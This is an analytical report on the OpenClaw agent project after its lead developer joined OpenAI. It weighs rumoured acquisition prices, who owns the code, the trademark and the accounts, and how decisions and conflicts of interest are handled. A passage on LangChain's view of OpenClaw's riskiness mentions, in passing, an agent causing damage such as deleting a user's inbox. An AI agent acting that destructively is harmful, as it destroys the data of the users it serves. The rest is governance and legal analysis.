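The reported prices differ mainly in what the money was supposed to be for. Engadget wrote that OpenAI and Meta had both reportedly made offers in the "billions", citing Implicator.AI, a site that covers the AI industry. Gennaro Cuofano (2026), in *OpenAI-OpenClaw Deal & the War for Personal Agents*, stated it as fact on February 16: "Both offered billions." Neither statement implies that anyone offered to buy the project, because an offer to Steinberger might have consisted of salary and shares in the company he was joining.

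In other accounts, the offers were for OpenClaw itself. Linas (2026), in *The First One-Person Unicorn*, wrote that both companies had reportedly submitted "billion-dollar acquisition bids for the project". AI Coachella Valley's *OpenAI Acquires OpenClaw for $1 Billion* (2026), dated February 16, reported that OpenAI had bought OpenClaw for about that price and that Meta had bid the same amount. According to the newsletter AI Agents Gone Wild, OpenAI had "acquired the company, reportedly in a multibillion-dollar deal". The newsletter did not name the company, and there was no obvious company behind OpenClaw.

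Several of these pieces are undated, so it is hard to tell who copied whom. The best lead to the claim's origin is Engadget's credit to Implicator.AI, which is another news site rather than a primary source such as a contract or a person who saw the offers.

The evidence against the figure is somewhat better. Entrepreneur reported that OpenAI had not disclosed Steinberger's pay but that a source put it "well under $1 billion". Heath's sources said that Meta had offered more money than OpenAI. If both reports are right, Meta may have offered a billion dollars or more, but OpenAI did not, at least not as pay. Both rely on anonymous sources. Taken together with Roytburg's guess of a "six-figure-plus" offer, they suggest that OpenAI's offer could have been anywhere from six figures to several hundred million dollars.

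OpenAI could in principle have paid for the project separately, but it is hard to see what it would have got for the money. In the Inflection and Windsurf deals, the money went to companies that had investors to satisfy and technology that outsiders could not use without permission. OpenClaw's code was free to everybody. Linas pointed out that the project had no employees or revenue and was losing money every month. He offered this as part of what made the story irresistible, but it is also a good reason to doubt the price.

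The billion-dollar figure may have lasted because it turned the news that a well-known programmer had taken a job in February into a story people already wanted to tell. People in the industry had been predicting for some time that AI would let a single person build a "unicorn," a startup worth at least a billion dollars, and Linas's title says that this had happened.

### A purchase, an acqui-hire, or control

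People who say that OpenAI acquired OpenClaw may mean that it bought the project, made an acqui-hire, or gained control without buying anything. The evidence differs for each claim.

Steinberger did not own all of OpenClaw's code, but he could have sold OpenAI the name, the web domains and the accounts. No outlet has described such a sale, produced a document or quoted anyone who took part in one. The two reports closest to first-hand, Heath's and The Information's, are about hiring. A private company can buy a few assets without telling anyone, so a sale remains possible, and what became of the name and the accounts needs checking separately. Still, the people who wrote that a purchase had happened gave no sign of knowing more than was in the two announcements.

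"Acqui-hire" is closer. OpenAI wanted Steinberger because of OpenClaw, and would probably not have made the same offer to the developer of a PDF toolkit. Cuofano and Leanware used the term, and Calacanis tried it. But it usually implies hiring a whole team, and OpenAI announced the hire of one man. If the term covers any hire of a founder because of what he built, then it applies, but the founders of the OpenClaw Foundation could accept it without conceding anything, since it would mean only that OpenAI hired Steinberger.

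The founders and their critics do disagree about control. Fortune (2026) reported on February 19 that critics were asking whether Steinberger had sold out by "ceding to OpenAI so quickly", though a person can cede something without selling it.

### How OpenAI could gain control without buying anything

OpenAI did not need to buy OpenClaw's code, because the MIT license already let it use every line. The most valuable part of the project to OpenAI would have been Steinberger himself, who had written most of the software, decided what went into it, and was the person whom users and contributors followed. Hiring him gave OpenAI his working time and kept him away from Meta. Buying the project would have cost more, and it would have delivered less if he had then left.

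The founders' own plan adds to this argument. Morin promised that Steinberger would keep making the technical decisions and presented this as a protection for the project, but from February on, Steinberger was an OpenAI employee. Nobody at OpenAI would have to give him orders, because he would know from his daily work which features would help his employer's agents and which would mostly help a competitor's, and he would have to make an effort to disregard that. By late March, Heath reported, he was also building a team at OpenAI, so he had colleagues there with their own plans.

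VentureBeat wrote that OpenAI was already sponsoring the project "and may have influence over its direction". This modest claim was probably true when VentureBeat published it.

Harrison Chase, who runs LangChain, a company that makes tools for building agents, told VentureBeat that OpenClaw succeeded because it was "unhinged", and that his own employees were not allowed to install it on company laptops. "OpenAI is never going to release anything like that," he said. "They can't release anything like that." Chase doubted that acquiring the project would bring OpenAI much closer to the safe version that businesses want. But his remark suggests why OpenAI might prefer not to own it. With OpenClaw in a foundation, OpenAI can learn from an agent that takes risks OpenAI could not take under its own name, and it does not own the product responsible when the agent does damage, such as deleting a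 user's inbox. Olson warned that OpenClaw might become a security nightmare for OpenAI, and a separate foundation would shield the company from some of that risk.

Gruber and Battelle both drew on OpenAI's own history. Gruber's joke about the word "open" works because readers know that OpenAI stopped publishing its most capable models. Battelle made the comparison explicit, recalling that OpenAI began as a nonprofit "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". OpenAI set up a for-profit arm in 2019 and restructured it in 2025 into a company that can have ordinary shareholders. A nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, still formally controls that company. This may be the most uncomfortable part of the comparison for Morin and Steinberger, because it shows that a charity can keep formal control of an organization while the business under it grows into something the founders had said they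 would not build.

Battelle thought this was normal. Home computers, web browsers, mobile phones, social networks and app stores all began with people tinkering, he wrote, and a few efficient corporations ended up controlling them. On this view, it doesn't matter much whether Steinberger and Altman meant what they said in February, because a project with one very rich backer comes to depend on that backer and gradually adopts its preferences.

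Parts of Battelle's argument are weaker than they look. OpenAI changed its structure largely because training large models takes enormous amounts of money, which donors were not going to provide. OpenClaw doesn't face the same pressure, because it trains no models and ordinary fundraising could cover its ten salaries. Battelle's list of examples also leaves out Linux, which began as one student's project and which rival corporations have used in their products for decades without any of them taking it over. When he wrote that OpenClaw would now have "nearly unlimited resources", neither OpenAI nor Steinberger had said how much support the company would give.

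Tom's Guide rejected the fear of a "ClosedClaw" on different grounds. It doubted that OpenAI would betray users' trust while its position was precarious and a campaign called QuitGPT was growing. This reason holds only while OpenAI has to worry about its reputation. Tom's Guide conceded that the foundation could be closed off later, and added that OpenAI might build its own version of OpenClaw into a ChatGPT subscription. The MIT license would allow this, and the open version would remain intact, though Steinberger might give it less attention.

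A company has influence over a project if the people who run it take the company's wishes into account, and almost any employer of a lead developer has that. It has control if it can get its way even when those people and the other maintainers object. VentureBeat claimed only that OpenAI may have influence, while the first version of Battelle's post claimed control, but nothing either of them cited shows that OpenAI had control. That evidence would have to come from particular decisions, such as one about a change that OpenAI wanted and maintainers from other companies opposed. Between February and July, there was no working foundation that could have handled such a dispute.

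## Who owns the code, the name and the accounts

No public record for OpenClaw lists OpenAI as an owner, which supports the founders' account, since ownership usually leaves records. But the records also contain little evidence that the OpenClaw Foundation owns the project. The clearest record, which concerns the name, points to a little-known Austrian company that neither the February posts nor the July announcement mentioned.

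### The code

The *Credits* page of OpenClaw's official documentation gives the license as "MIT, copyright OpenClaw Foundation". In June 2026, the copy of that page in the OpenClaw package had a joke about lobsters in place of the foundation's name. By August, the new notice was also in the README, the text that introduces the code on GitHub.

Under US law, a copyright owner has to sign a written document to transfer the copyright, so a copyright notice isn't enough. Neither the credits page nor the README mentions such a document.

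Without such documents, the copyright stays with many people. Steinberger wrote most of the early code in Austria, where authors can't sell their copyright, though they can grant someone else the exclusive right to use a work. The other contributors, nearly 2,000 by April, still hold the rights to their own parts. Some projects avoid this by having contributors sign an agreement that hands over the copyright or lets the project release their work on any terms it likes. The README mentions no such agreement, and GitHub's default is that contributions come under the project's existing license.

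Some of the code's owners are companies whose employees work on the project. The foundation probably owns what its six engineers have written since it hired them, and Microsoft, Red Hat and Tencent probably own parts because they contribute too.

OpenAI most likely owns the copyright in some of OpenClaw's code too. Steinberger has worked there since February, and according to the July post on the OpenClaw blog, he leads a team called Claw Labs, which works on improvements shared with OpenClaw. Unless his contract says otherwise, OpenAI owns the copyright in whatever he and his team write for the project as part of their jobs. The claim that OpenAI owns no part of OpenClaw is probably a little too strong. In practice this makes almost no difference, because code that OpenAI's employees contribute comes under the same MIT license as everybody else's.

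Some of the code may have no owner, because work without a human author has no copyright. The US Copyright Office says that someone who only gives an AI system prompts is generally not the author of the result. The founders write that Steinberger "prompted it into existence". The README in a user's copy of the repository from August says AI-assisted changes are welcome, and its list of contributors includes an account called "claude" and another belonging to Jules, Google's coding agent. People also selected, edited and arranged the code, so it is hard to say how much of it lacks a human author.

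Nobody could have sold OpenAI the copyright in OpenClaw as a whole, and a buyer would have gained little from it under the MIT license.

### The name

The UK Intellectual Property Office's *Trade Mark Journal No.2026/010* (2026), published on March 6, lists an application to register "OPENCLAW" as a trademark. The applicant is Amantus Machina GmbH, which appears to be an Austrian limited company. It applied on February 13, the day before Steinberger announced his move. The company claimed the filing date of an earlier Austrian application, made on January 29, the day before he announced the name. An international treaty lets a company that applies for a trademark in one country keep that date for applications it makes in other countries within six months.

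Amantus Machina is probably Steinberger's own company. A published biography of him cites an official Austrian notice about the company for his year of birth, and such notices name the people who run or own a company. If it is his, OpenClaw did have a company behind it, or at least behind its name, and OpenAI could in principle have bought that company.

The application covers AI software, virtual assistants and AI offered as an online service. Once registered, the trademark would let its holder object to a rival program called OpenClaw or to a hosting company selling its service under that name. Amantus Machina applied on the same day for "CLAWHUB", the name of the store where OpenClaw users share skills, according to the UK Intellectual Property Office.

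These were applications, and anyone with an earlier right had at least two months after publication to oppose them. OpenAI was an obvious potential objector because of the word "Open", but Lyall reports in *Goodbye Moltbot* that Steinberger had confirmed directly with the company that it had no objection. Its confirmation gave OpenAI no rights in the name. If anything, it shows that in late January Steinberger was treating OpenAI as an outsider that might object.

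The name's ownership since March is less clear. The foundation may have received the trademark in the transfer that Willison expected in February, and the UK register would normally record that. But the July announcement does not mention a transfer of the trademark, the domain or the accounts, and the notice on the credits page covers only copyright.

The UK filing also has no effect in the United States or the European Union. The name would need a separate registration in each, although US law gives some protection to an unregistered name that is in use. The founders have not said who holds the name in either place. Both registers are public, so the foundation could show who holds it by citing an entry.

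If Amantus Machina holds the trademark, it can sell it to anyone, including OpenAI, its owner's employer. The foundation, as a charity, could not simply give a valuable name to a company. Until the foundation shows that it has the name, which is the hardest part of OpenClaw to copy, an OpenAI employee may personally control it.

### The accounts

Whoever controls the project's accounts can decide what runs on users' computers. On Mac and Linux, the standard installation command downloads a script from the project's website and runs it immediately. Other users install OpenClaw from npm, a public registry of JavaScript packages, with a command that fetches the latest version. The founders say 4.5 million new "claws" appear every week, so a bad release could do damage quickly.

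| Asset | What its holder can do | Public evidence of who holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Web domain | Change the website and the installation script | Steinberger bought the domains in January; the foundation publishes its news on the site |
| GitHub organization | Appoint maintainers, accept changes, close the repository | The README says that the foundation develops OpenClaw |
| npm package | Publish the version that users get by default | No legal owner named in the README |
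| ClawHub | Accept and remove skills | Amantus Machina applied for the name in the UK |
| iPhone app | Update the app or withdraw it | Seller not established |
| Discord bots | Read and store messages in the channels they can access | The terms name "the OpenClaw project" and its maintainers |

No public document records a transfer of the code, the name or the accounts to the foundation. The terms for the Discord bots took effect on August 20, six weeks after the foundation's launch, but they call the operator "the OpenClaw project" and do not name the foundation or any other legal entity (OpenClaw, 2026). The bots' data is on rented servers in the United States and Germany and on machines that maintainers run themselves. A project can't own a server or sign a rental contract, so some person or organization must be doing this on its behalf.

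The founders may not have updated the paperwork. Missing records are also weaker evidence about who owns an account than about who owns a trademark, since sites like GitHub and npm mostly show usernames. Steinberger could have signed everything over to the foundation in July and kept the same passwords.

The iPhone app should be easier to check, because Apple shows the seller's name on every App Store listing. Hall reported the launch of the official iPhone and Android apps on June 29, nine days before the foundation's announcement, which does not mention them. If the seller was a person or Amantus Machina at that point, the foundation would have needed the app transferred to its own Apple account.

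### How OpenAI announces a purchase

OpenAI publicly announced acquisitions of other companies during the same months. On June 11 it said it would acquire Ona, whose software lets coding agents keep working in the cloud after the programmer shuts down the laptop. The purchase depended on regulatory approval and other conditions. The two companies would remain separate until it closed, and Ona's team would then join OpenAI. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI acquires AI agent orchestration startup Ona* (2026) adds that Ona's official name is Gitpod GmbH and that the terms were not disclosed.

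The February posts did not mention a purchase, a closing date or regulators. The lack of a price is only weak evidence that there was no purchase, since OpenAI did not disclose a price for Ona either.

Astral is a closer comparison, because it makes open-source tools, which millions of programmers use to manage, check and tidy up Python code. On March 19, less than five weeks after the OpenClaw posts, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would acquire Astral, using much the same language about regulators and closing as it later used for Ona. It promised to keep supporting Astral's open-source tools, which is close to what Altman had promised for OpenClaw, but it did not announce a foundation for them. OpenAI was evidently willing to use the word "acquire" for a popular open-source project when it was buying the company behind it.

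No comparable announcement about OpenClaw has surfaced. This is good evidence against the reported billion-dollar purchase, which OpenAI would have struggled to keep secret and had little reason to hide. It is weaker evidence against a small purchase, because OpenAI could have bought the name and a few domains from Amantus Machina for a modest sum without telling anyone. It might have preferred to keep such a deal quiet because OpenClaw's users were so nervous.

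The trademark journal provides some evidence against that too. Three weeks after Steinberger announced his move, it still listed Amantus Machina as the applicant, though a buyer can be slow to record a change. The timing of the application is weak evidence either way, because a founder might secure the rights to a name before selling it, before giving it to a charity, or because someone had just stolen his previous one.

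OpenAI could also have bought Amantus Machina. Austria's company register lists the shareholders of a GmbH, so it should show such a sale, but the outlets that reported a purchase did not cite an entry. On the available evidence, OpenAI very probably did not buy OpenClaw. It is less certain that the foundation has received everything it would need to protect the project.

### If the license changed tomorrow

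If whoever holds the OpenClaw name also controls the accounts, they could make the next version free for personal use only and charge businesses for it. The MIT license allows this without the contributors' consent.

A user who has already installed OpenClaw would notice nothing at first if its license terms changed. The Gateway would still run on the same computer, with the same files and access to outside models. The installed version would also stay open. Kilo, a company that sells hosted OpenClaw, writes in *OpenClaw founder to OpenAI...now what?* that this "can't change for today's code". But a user who installed the latest version would get the new terms, and one who refused to update would soon be running software with known security flaws.

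Somebody would therefore have to start a fork and keep it secure. The fork could include all the code published under the old license, along with its history, which had reached 80,789 commits by August, and the documentation if that is under the same license. It would not have the website, the installation command, the npm package or the official apps. Its developers would have to find a new name, set up their own skill store and persuade people to switch. Developers who published skills on ClawHub could publish them again elsewhere, but the fork could copy those skills without asking only where their licenses allowed it.

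Most of this has precedent. In August 2023 HashiCorp changed the license of Terraform, a widely used tool for setting up cloud servers, so that competitors could no longer build their products on new versions. Some of those competitors started a fork from the last open version. It joined the Linux Foundation in September under the name OpenTofu and had a stable release by January. HashiCorp also changed the terms of its online registry of Terraform add-ons to allow use only with Terraform, so OpenTofu had to set up its own. ClawHub's holder could similarly bar a fork of OpenClaw from using ClawHub.

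A fork also can't use improvements that the original project makes after the change. In April 2024, HashiCorp's lawyers accused OpenTofu of copying code from a newer version of Terraform, which OpenTofu denied. If a fork of OpenClaw kept the MIT license, a closed OpenClaw could still copy all of the fork's improvements.

Redis, a database that keeps data in memory, is the closer match for OpenClaw because its license was almost as permissive as MIT. In March 2024 the company behind it moved new versions to terms meant to stop cloud companies from selling Redis as a service without paying. Eight days later the Linux Foundation announced a fork called Valkey, led by several experienced Redis developers and supported by Amazon, Google and Oracle. The following year the company again offered an open-source license, though a stricter one than before, but Valkey was already well established and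 continued.

Redis shows how control of a project can pass to a company without anyone breaking a promise. Salvatore Sanfilippo created Redis in 2009 and joined the company in 2015, and the company later obtained the trademark. He stepped down as the project's leader in 2020, so it was the company that decided to change the license four years later, after its needs had changed. OpenClaw's founders can rule out a similar transfer of the name by showing that it belongs to the foundation.

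Kilo is confident that the community would fork OpenClaw if OpenAI took control of the foundation, and cites Elasticsearch and MongoDB as precedents. Elasticsearch, a search engine, is a good example, since Amazon forked it in 2021. MongoDB is a poor one, because no fork of comparable importance followed the database's move to a stricter license in 2018, and competitors mostly wrote their own compatible software instead. A fork needs a backer with spare engineers and a strong reason to assign them to it.

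Several companies probably have reason to support a fork of OpenClaw. Microsoft's workplace agent, Scout, runs on OpenClaw technology, and Nvidia offers NemoClaw, which installs OpenClaw with Nvidia's own models and security software. Red Hat, which sells open-source software to businesses, has an OpenClaw team that includes a core maintainer, and Tencent has assigned full-time maintainers. Any of them would find it cheaper to support a fork than to rebuild a product. Ordinary users would depend on these companies to maintain the fork, and might not like everything they added.

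Kilo also argues that projects which closed their code were usually backed by a company whose whole business was that one project. HashiCorp fits this only partly, since it sold several products, but the general point is sound. A charity with no investors has much less reason to charge for OpenClaw, though that protects the project only if the charity holds the name.

### Closed products from open code

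OpenClaw's MIT license already allows OpenAI to build a closed product from the code. OpenAI could copy it into ChatGPT or Codex, its coding agent, and keep its changes secret. It would have to include the copyright notice, but this usually goes in a long list of credits that few people read. Copyleft open-source licenses require a company that distributes a modified version to release the modified code, but Steinberger did not choose one.

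Microsoft, Nvidia, Kilo and Anthropic have the same right. OpenAI's advantage is that it employs the person who knows the code best. He can tell his colleagues which parts are worth copying and which he would now write differently.

If OpenAI owned the name, it could call its product OpenClaw and stop others from doing so. At present it would need the trademark holder's permission to use the name as its own, although it could truthfully say that a product was based on OpenClaw. OpenAI may not think the OpenClaw name is worth paying for, since ChatGPT is already one of the best-known names in software.

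## Who makes the decisions

Steinberger makes the decisions, according to the founders. In July he and Morin wrote that he "keeps making the calls, especially the technical ones", while OpenAI pays his salary. Dozens of other people sort and check proposed changes every day, and most changes probably never need his attention. But the foundation has published no rule that lets anyone overrule him or that covers decisions affecting his employer.

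### From a proposal to a release

Anyone with a GitHub account can open a pull request to fix a bug or make another small change. In an early guide, OpenClaw asked contributors who wanted to add a feature to start a discussion on GitHub or Discord first.

Two programs, described in OpenClaw's *Pull request review flow*, then help the maintainers with the queue. Barnacle follows fixed rules and can label or close a request that lacks evidence, belongs in a plugin (an add-on to the main program), or comes from an author who already has more than 20 open. ClawSweeper reviews requests with AI and comments on what to improve. Its approval counts only as evidence, and a maintainer still decides whether to merge the change (add it to the project's code).

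Maintainers often rewrite the code they receive. OpenClaw's *Review And Validation* says they should treat a pull request as a problem report first and code second, and write a better solution if the submitted one is poor. Josh Lehman, a maintainer, says in GitHub's *OpenClaw went viral. Meet the maintainers building and securing it* (2026) that OpenClaw is the first project where he saw this become normal.

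Maintainers may merge their own work without review only if it is trivial, according to OpenClaw's onboarding notes. OpenClaw's *Maintainer Handbook* also lists changes that maintainers should discuss with each other first, such as a new setting, a new or removed plugin, or anything longer than about 5,000 lines. Only an administrator can approve a new repository. Under OpenClaw's *PR Operations*, a maintainer can merge a request, close it as a duplicate, close it as not planned, or defer it. None of these documents describes a vote or an appeal.

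A merged change may not reach users in the next version, because the project can prepare a release on a separate copy of the code, called a release branch, while other work continues. Maintainers who want a fix included in that release must explain why and tag Steinberger, "so the release operator can make an explicit pick decision", according to OpenClaw's *Release Branches*. It is unclear from this wording whether Steinberger is the operator or someone the operator consults. A test version comes out first, and somebody checks it by hand before the stable version is released.

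### Whom the maintainers work for

In a daily activity report for May 25, OpenClaw (2026) counted 45 people with maintainer access. Some also had special rights over releases or security, or were administrators, who can normally add and remove other people. The report and an earlier one, which OpenClaw (2026) compiled for May 11, give employers for most of the people who were active on those days. These are the ones who worked for larger companies:

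| Employer | Maintainers | Special rights or area |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Omar Shahine, Gio Della-Libera, Galin Iliev, Scott Hanselman | None shown |
| OpenAI | Nik Pash, Kevin Lin, Sarah Fortune | Pash is responsible for the connection to Codex |
| Tencent | Zhengnan Niu, Yuehua Li, Mason Huang | Huang has security rights |
| Atlassian | Jesse Merhi, Alex Knight | Merhi has security rights |
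| Red Hat | Sally O'Malley | None shown |
| Nvidia | Jacob Tomlinson | Security rights |
| Hugging Face | Onur Solmaz | Responsible for local models |

Others worked for small firms or for themselves. Ayaan Zaidi, who looks after the Telegram connection, worked at a drug-discovery startup. *OpenClaw Struggles to Grow Up After Overnight Success* (Osawa and Drew) described the project as "still managed by a group of volunteers". That description fits people like Zaidi, but it less clearly fits an engineer whom Tencent has assigned to the project.

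The range of employers supports Steinberger's statement in April that he had deliberately spread maintainers across companies. No company employed close to a majority of them. None of the maintainers whose employers were reported worked for Anthropic or Google, the companies most likely to object if OpenClaw began to favor OpenAI.

Release rights were much more concentrated. The four people shown with them were Steinberger, Koc, Patrick Erichsen and a second administrator, and OpenClaw listed all four under the foundation. An employee of Microsoft or Tencent could therefore help decide what went into the code but probably could not release a version alone.

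OpenAI appears much less involved when Steinberger is listed under the foundation. Over the two days, he made 627 of the 1,110 commits that the project counted, and the three maintainers listed under OpenAI made 12. OpenAI's share is therefore about 1% if he is counted under the foundation, and more than half if he is counted under OpenAI, which pays him. Two days are a small sample, and commits are a rough measure when AI agents write much of the code. In April, Steinberger said he was running five or six coding sessions at once. Still, the project evidently depended on him far more than a list of 45 people suggests.

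### Steinberger's two jobs

OpenClaw (2026) had given Steinberger the title "Benevolent Dictator" in its guide for contributors by February 10, four days before he announced his move. Open-source programmers use the phrase, half jokingly, for a founder who makes the final decision on everything. Contributors accept this arrangement because the founder usually has good judgment and they can leave with a copy of the code if that changes.

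The *Peter Steinberger* page on OpenClaw's site now lists his title as "Clawfather, OpenClaw Foundation". But he is not among the ten employees the foundation named in July, so it apparently doesn't employ him. The title doesn't mention his actual employer.

OpenAI hired him to strengthen its own products, as Mijares Torres reported in February. It has since put him in charge of Claw Labs. In the July post on the OpenClaw blog, the founders say this team works on "shared product improvements", but they do not give its size, name its other members or explain what "shared" means. Claw Labs could be writing improvements for OpenClaw that anyone can use, turning ideas from OpenClaw into OpenAI products, or both. The MIT license allows either. Pash, Lin and Fortune may belong to the team, though neither activity report lists them as members.

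Steinberger can be on both sides of a decision, because he has a say in what OpenAI offers OpenClaw as head of Claw Labs and the last word on accepting it as head of OpenClaw. When an engineer on his team proposes a change, it needs approval from a project their boss runs. Another maintainer can review the change, but will know it came from Steinberger's team.

The rule against merging one's own work without review presumably applies to Steinberger too, but it would be hard to follow at his pace. He made 240 commits on May 25 alone. AI reviewers could check that many for bugs in a day, but it seems unlikely that another person considered whether each one was good for the project.

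OpenAI cannot give the foundation orders, but like any employer, it can normally tell Steinberger what to work on, judge his work and reassign him. His contract may prevent his managers from overriding his decisions about OpenClaw. In February he mentioned "strong commitments" from OpenAI, but those concerned the time he could give the community. A clause that left the decisions to him would be some of the best evidence for the founders' case, but neither he nor OpenAI has published one.

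### The board, the chief architect and the councils

Morin is the only board member the foundation has named. He became its first in March, and by late August a profile of OpenClaw by the conference organizer AI Engineer listed him as chairperson. Coverage of the launch called him the first external member, which suggests that at least one insider also has a seat. Steinberger is the obvious candidate, but neither man has a board title in the July post they both signed. It is therefore unclear whether an OpenAI employee votes on the foundation's budget or its dealings with OpenAI.

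Koc, the chief architect, is the most senior technical person on the foundation's staff. According to AI Engineer's *Vincent Koc*, he designs the architecture and the systems for testing, monitoring and securing agents, and previously worked on AI research at the software company Comet. He still had the job in late November, when The New Stack interviewed him. If a decision put Steinberger in a conflict of interest, Koc would be the natural choice to make it instead, since the foundation pays his salary.

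No public document defines his authority relative to Steinberger's. He told GitHub that Steinberger ignored him at first, so he turned to security to get noticed. That was early in the project, but it fairly describes how a benevolent dictatorship works, with people competing for the founder's attention to gain influence.

The foundation's four councils cover agent identity, agent profiles, evaluations and enterprise deployment. The founders have not said who sits on the councils, how members join or how the councils make decisions. The councils' job is to work on standards, and nothing suggests that they can accept or reject code. But the evaluations council's work could become sensitive, because the choice of tests affects which company's models look best.

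### What the foundation has not published

Some coverage of the launch reported that the foundation had a charter, a technical steering committee and clear policies on who can ship what. The release rules show that at least some of those policies exist. The July announcement and the maintainers' handbook mention neither a charter nor a committee, and no copy of a charter or list of committee members has surfaced. A committee that steered technical work would also fit badly with Steinberger's role, since AI Engineer still described him in August as the person making the technical decisions.

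Lawyers often use "charter" for the articles of incorporation that a nonprofit corporation files with its state, so a charter must exist in that narrow sense. These articles tend to be short and include little about who makes decisions.

The bylaws would be more useful, because they normally set out how directors join the board, how the other directors can remove them, and how many votes a decision needs. The foundation has not published its bylaws, a full list of its directors, its rules on conflicts of interest, or any document that gives Steinberger his authority.

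Many small charities don't post such papers on their websites, so the foundation isn't necessarily hiding anything. Some of the papers should still become available. A charity has to show its IRS application on request, and that application includes its articles, any bylaws it has adopted, and a question about a conflict-of-interest policy. The foundation's first annual return, probably due in 2027, should also name its directors and officers.

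A conflict-of-interest policy might be of limited help. The IRS's sample policy for charities is about money, such as a charity buying services from a company in which a director has a stake. A similar policy would probably keep Steinberger from voting on a contract with OpenAI if he is on the board, but it would not normally cover a pull request.

### A feature that OpenAI might not want

OpenAI now has its own product that does much of what OpenClaw does. On September 28, The Verge reported that the company was developing an agent platform code-named Aeon, meant as a "24/7 assistant", according to the machine-written summary in ClawBeat's *OpenAI’s AI agents need to catch up* (2026). Two days later, WIRED covered Dots, a class of always-on agents that OpenAI unveiled at its annual developer conference. According to the summary in ClawBeat's *The Battle to Be Your Personal AI Agent Is Here*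 (2026), Dots help without waiting for instructions and make some decisions themselves. Aeon may have been the code name for Dots, though neither summary connects them.

Suppose a developer wants OpenClaw to watch a user's calendar and inbox all day and act before the user asks. The developer has found a way to do this cheaply, but it relies on a capability that only Google's Gemini models have. The feature would give people a free alternative to Dots and a reason to choose Gemini over OpenAI's models.

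The proposal fits OpenClaw's stated priorities, which include "Supporting all major model providers" in the second group, after security, stability and easier setup. The developer could also avoid most of the approval process by writing a plugin, because nobody would then have to merge the feature into the main program. OpenClaw instructs AI reviewers to direct model providers and optional features to plugins wherever the existing connections are good enough. Erichsen, the foundation employee responsible for ClawHub, could remove the plugin from there, but the developer could offer it elsewhere.

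The plugin might need to do something OpenClaw does not yet allow, such as choosing a different model for each message. That would require a change to the main program, and maintainers are supposed to discuss such changes before making them. Reviewers also treat changes to how OpenClaw picks a provider as risky, even when they pass every test. These precautions are sensible for software that millions of people run, but they would also give a reluctant maintainer a defensible reason to delay the change.

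In May, Steinberger and Koc were responsible for the program's core, so the request to add the feature would probably go to them. Koc could approve it alone. A maintainer from Microsoft or Tencent might be technically able to merge it, but probably wouldn't do so against Steinberger's wishes. To get the feature into a release, its supporters might have to tag Steinberger again.

If Steinberger refused a developer's feature, other maintainers could argue with him, and the developer could point to the published priorities. Morin could ask him to reconsider, but the board has no published power to insist. It could try to remove his administrator rights, if the foundation controls the accounts, or tell its own staff to ignore him. Either would be a drastic response to a disagreement about one feature, and would contradict the promise that Steinberger makes the decisions. As a last resort, the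 developer could fork the project.

The proposal would more likely go unanswered than be refused, and a refusal would at least be visible. If a pull request has no maintainer assigned, an automated process marks it as stale after 14 days without activity and closes it a week later. The proposal could therefore be closed in three weeks without anyone deciding against it. With thousands of others waiting, nobody could tell whether Steinberger had avoided it or just hadn't seen it. Even if he had avoided it, he might have done so in good faith, because after months of working on agents at OpenAI he might think his own team's approach was better.

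There is no known public example of Steinberger blocking a competitor's feature. This is some evidence that he hasn't, because contributors who felt cheated would have good reason to complain, and reporters would want to hear from them. But Dots has been public only since late September. The maintainers' onboarding notes also forbid sharing anything from their private channel, so a dispute there could easily stay private.

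### "To protect it, not to control it"

The founders would say that a foundation should not choose features. "The foundation exists to protect it, not to control it," Morin told This Week in Startups in March. He said its role was to listen to the wider community and make sure people's views were heard, but that Steinberger had built OpenClaw and the foundation was "just here to serve".

In his April talk, *State of the Claw*, Steinberger gave a practical reason for leaving decisions with one person. According to a summary of the talk, he argued that changes that each look reasonable can add up to an incoherent program that is hard to maintain, so somebody has to turn many of them down. A board of companies might find that difficult. If Microsoft's representative wanted one feature and Tencent's another, the easiest way to keep both happy would be to accept both features.

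Other projects make the same separation. The Linux Foundation, for example, pays Linus Torvalds but does not tell him what to put into Linux. Morin's principle is sound for nearly all the decisions OpenClaw's maintainers make, because OpenAI has no particular interest in details such as how OpenClaw sends a Telegram message.

The principle works less well when the threat comes from the person making the decisions, or from his employer. To deal with this without taking over the project, the foundation could require Steinberger to hand Koc any decision that directly affects an OpenAI product, and to say publicly that he had done so. He would keep making the other decisions. Such a rule would be easy to write, although people would sometimes disagree about which decisions it covered.

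### Three other designs

According to the notes in *OpenClaw Foundation*, Steinberger and Morin modeled their arrangement on Ghostty, a free terminal program by Mitchell Hashimoto. The written summary of the April talk does not mention Ghostty, so the claim rests on one person's notes, but the resemblance is clear. Hashimoto announced in December 2025 that Hack Club, an existing charity, would handle Ghostty's money and legal affairs while he continued to lead the project. *OpenClaw Foundation* concludes that such a structure guarantees independence "even if the BDFL changes employers" (BDFL stands for "benevolent dictator for life").

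That conclusion goes too far. Hashimoto co-founded HashiCorp, which later changed Terraform's license, but he left in 2023 and did not work for a seller of a competing terminal when he made the arrangement with Hack Club. Ghostty's structure can keep donations from being spent on something else, but it was not designed for a leader whose employer sells a similar product, and copying it does not solve that problem.

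The Agentic AI Foundation gives companies a much more formal role. It is part of the Linux Foundation and began in December 2025 with projects from Anthropic, OpenAI and the payments company Block. Companies pay to be members, and the largest have seats on a board that controls the budget and admits new projects. An Amazon manager chairs the board, a Google manager is treasurer, and OpenAI also has a seat, according to the Agentic AI Foundation's *Governing Board*. Each project's maintainers make the decisions about its code. If OpenClaw belonged to this foundation, Steinberger could still turn down the Gemini feature, but Google could object from its seat on the board. The disadvantage is that programmers who aren't backed by a large company have less say over the money.

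Python, one of the most widely used programming languages, is the only one of the three to directly address the influence of employers. Its developers elect a five-member steering council, and no more than two members may work for the same company. If a member changes jobs and breaks that limit, someone has to step down. The developers can also remove a member, or the whole council, with a two-thirds vote. PEP 13, Python's governance document, explains that even the appearance of one company dominating the project could damage trust.

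| Project | Last word on the code | Who looks after the money | Limit on one company |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw | Steinberger, an OpenAI employee | OpenClaw Foundation, chaired by Morin | None published |
| Ghostty | Hashimoto, its founder | Hack Club | None on the founder's role |
| Agentic AI Foundation | Each project's maintainers | A board that includes competing companies | Companies share the board |
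| Python | An elected council of five | Python Software Foundation | Two council seats |

If OpenClaw had a council under Python's rules, Steinberger and one colleague from OpenAI could sit on it, but the three members from elsewhere could outvote them on the Gemini feature. The members could still ignore a request, but the developer would have five people to ask. A council would also slow decisions in a project that made hundreds of commits a day.

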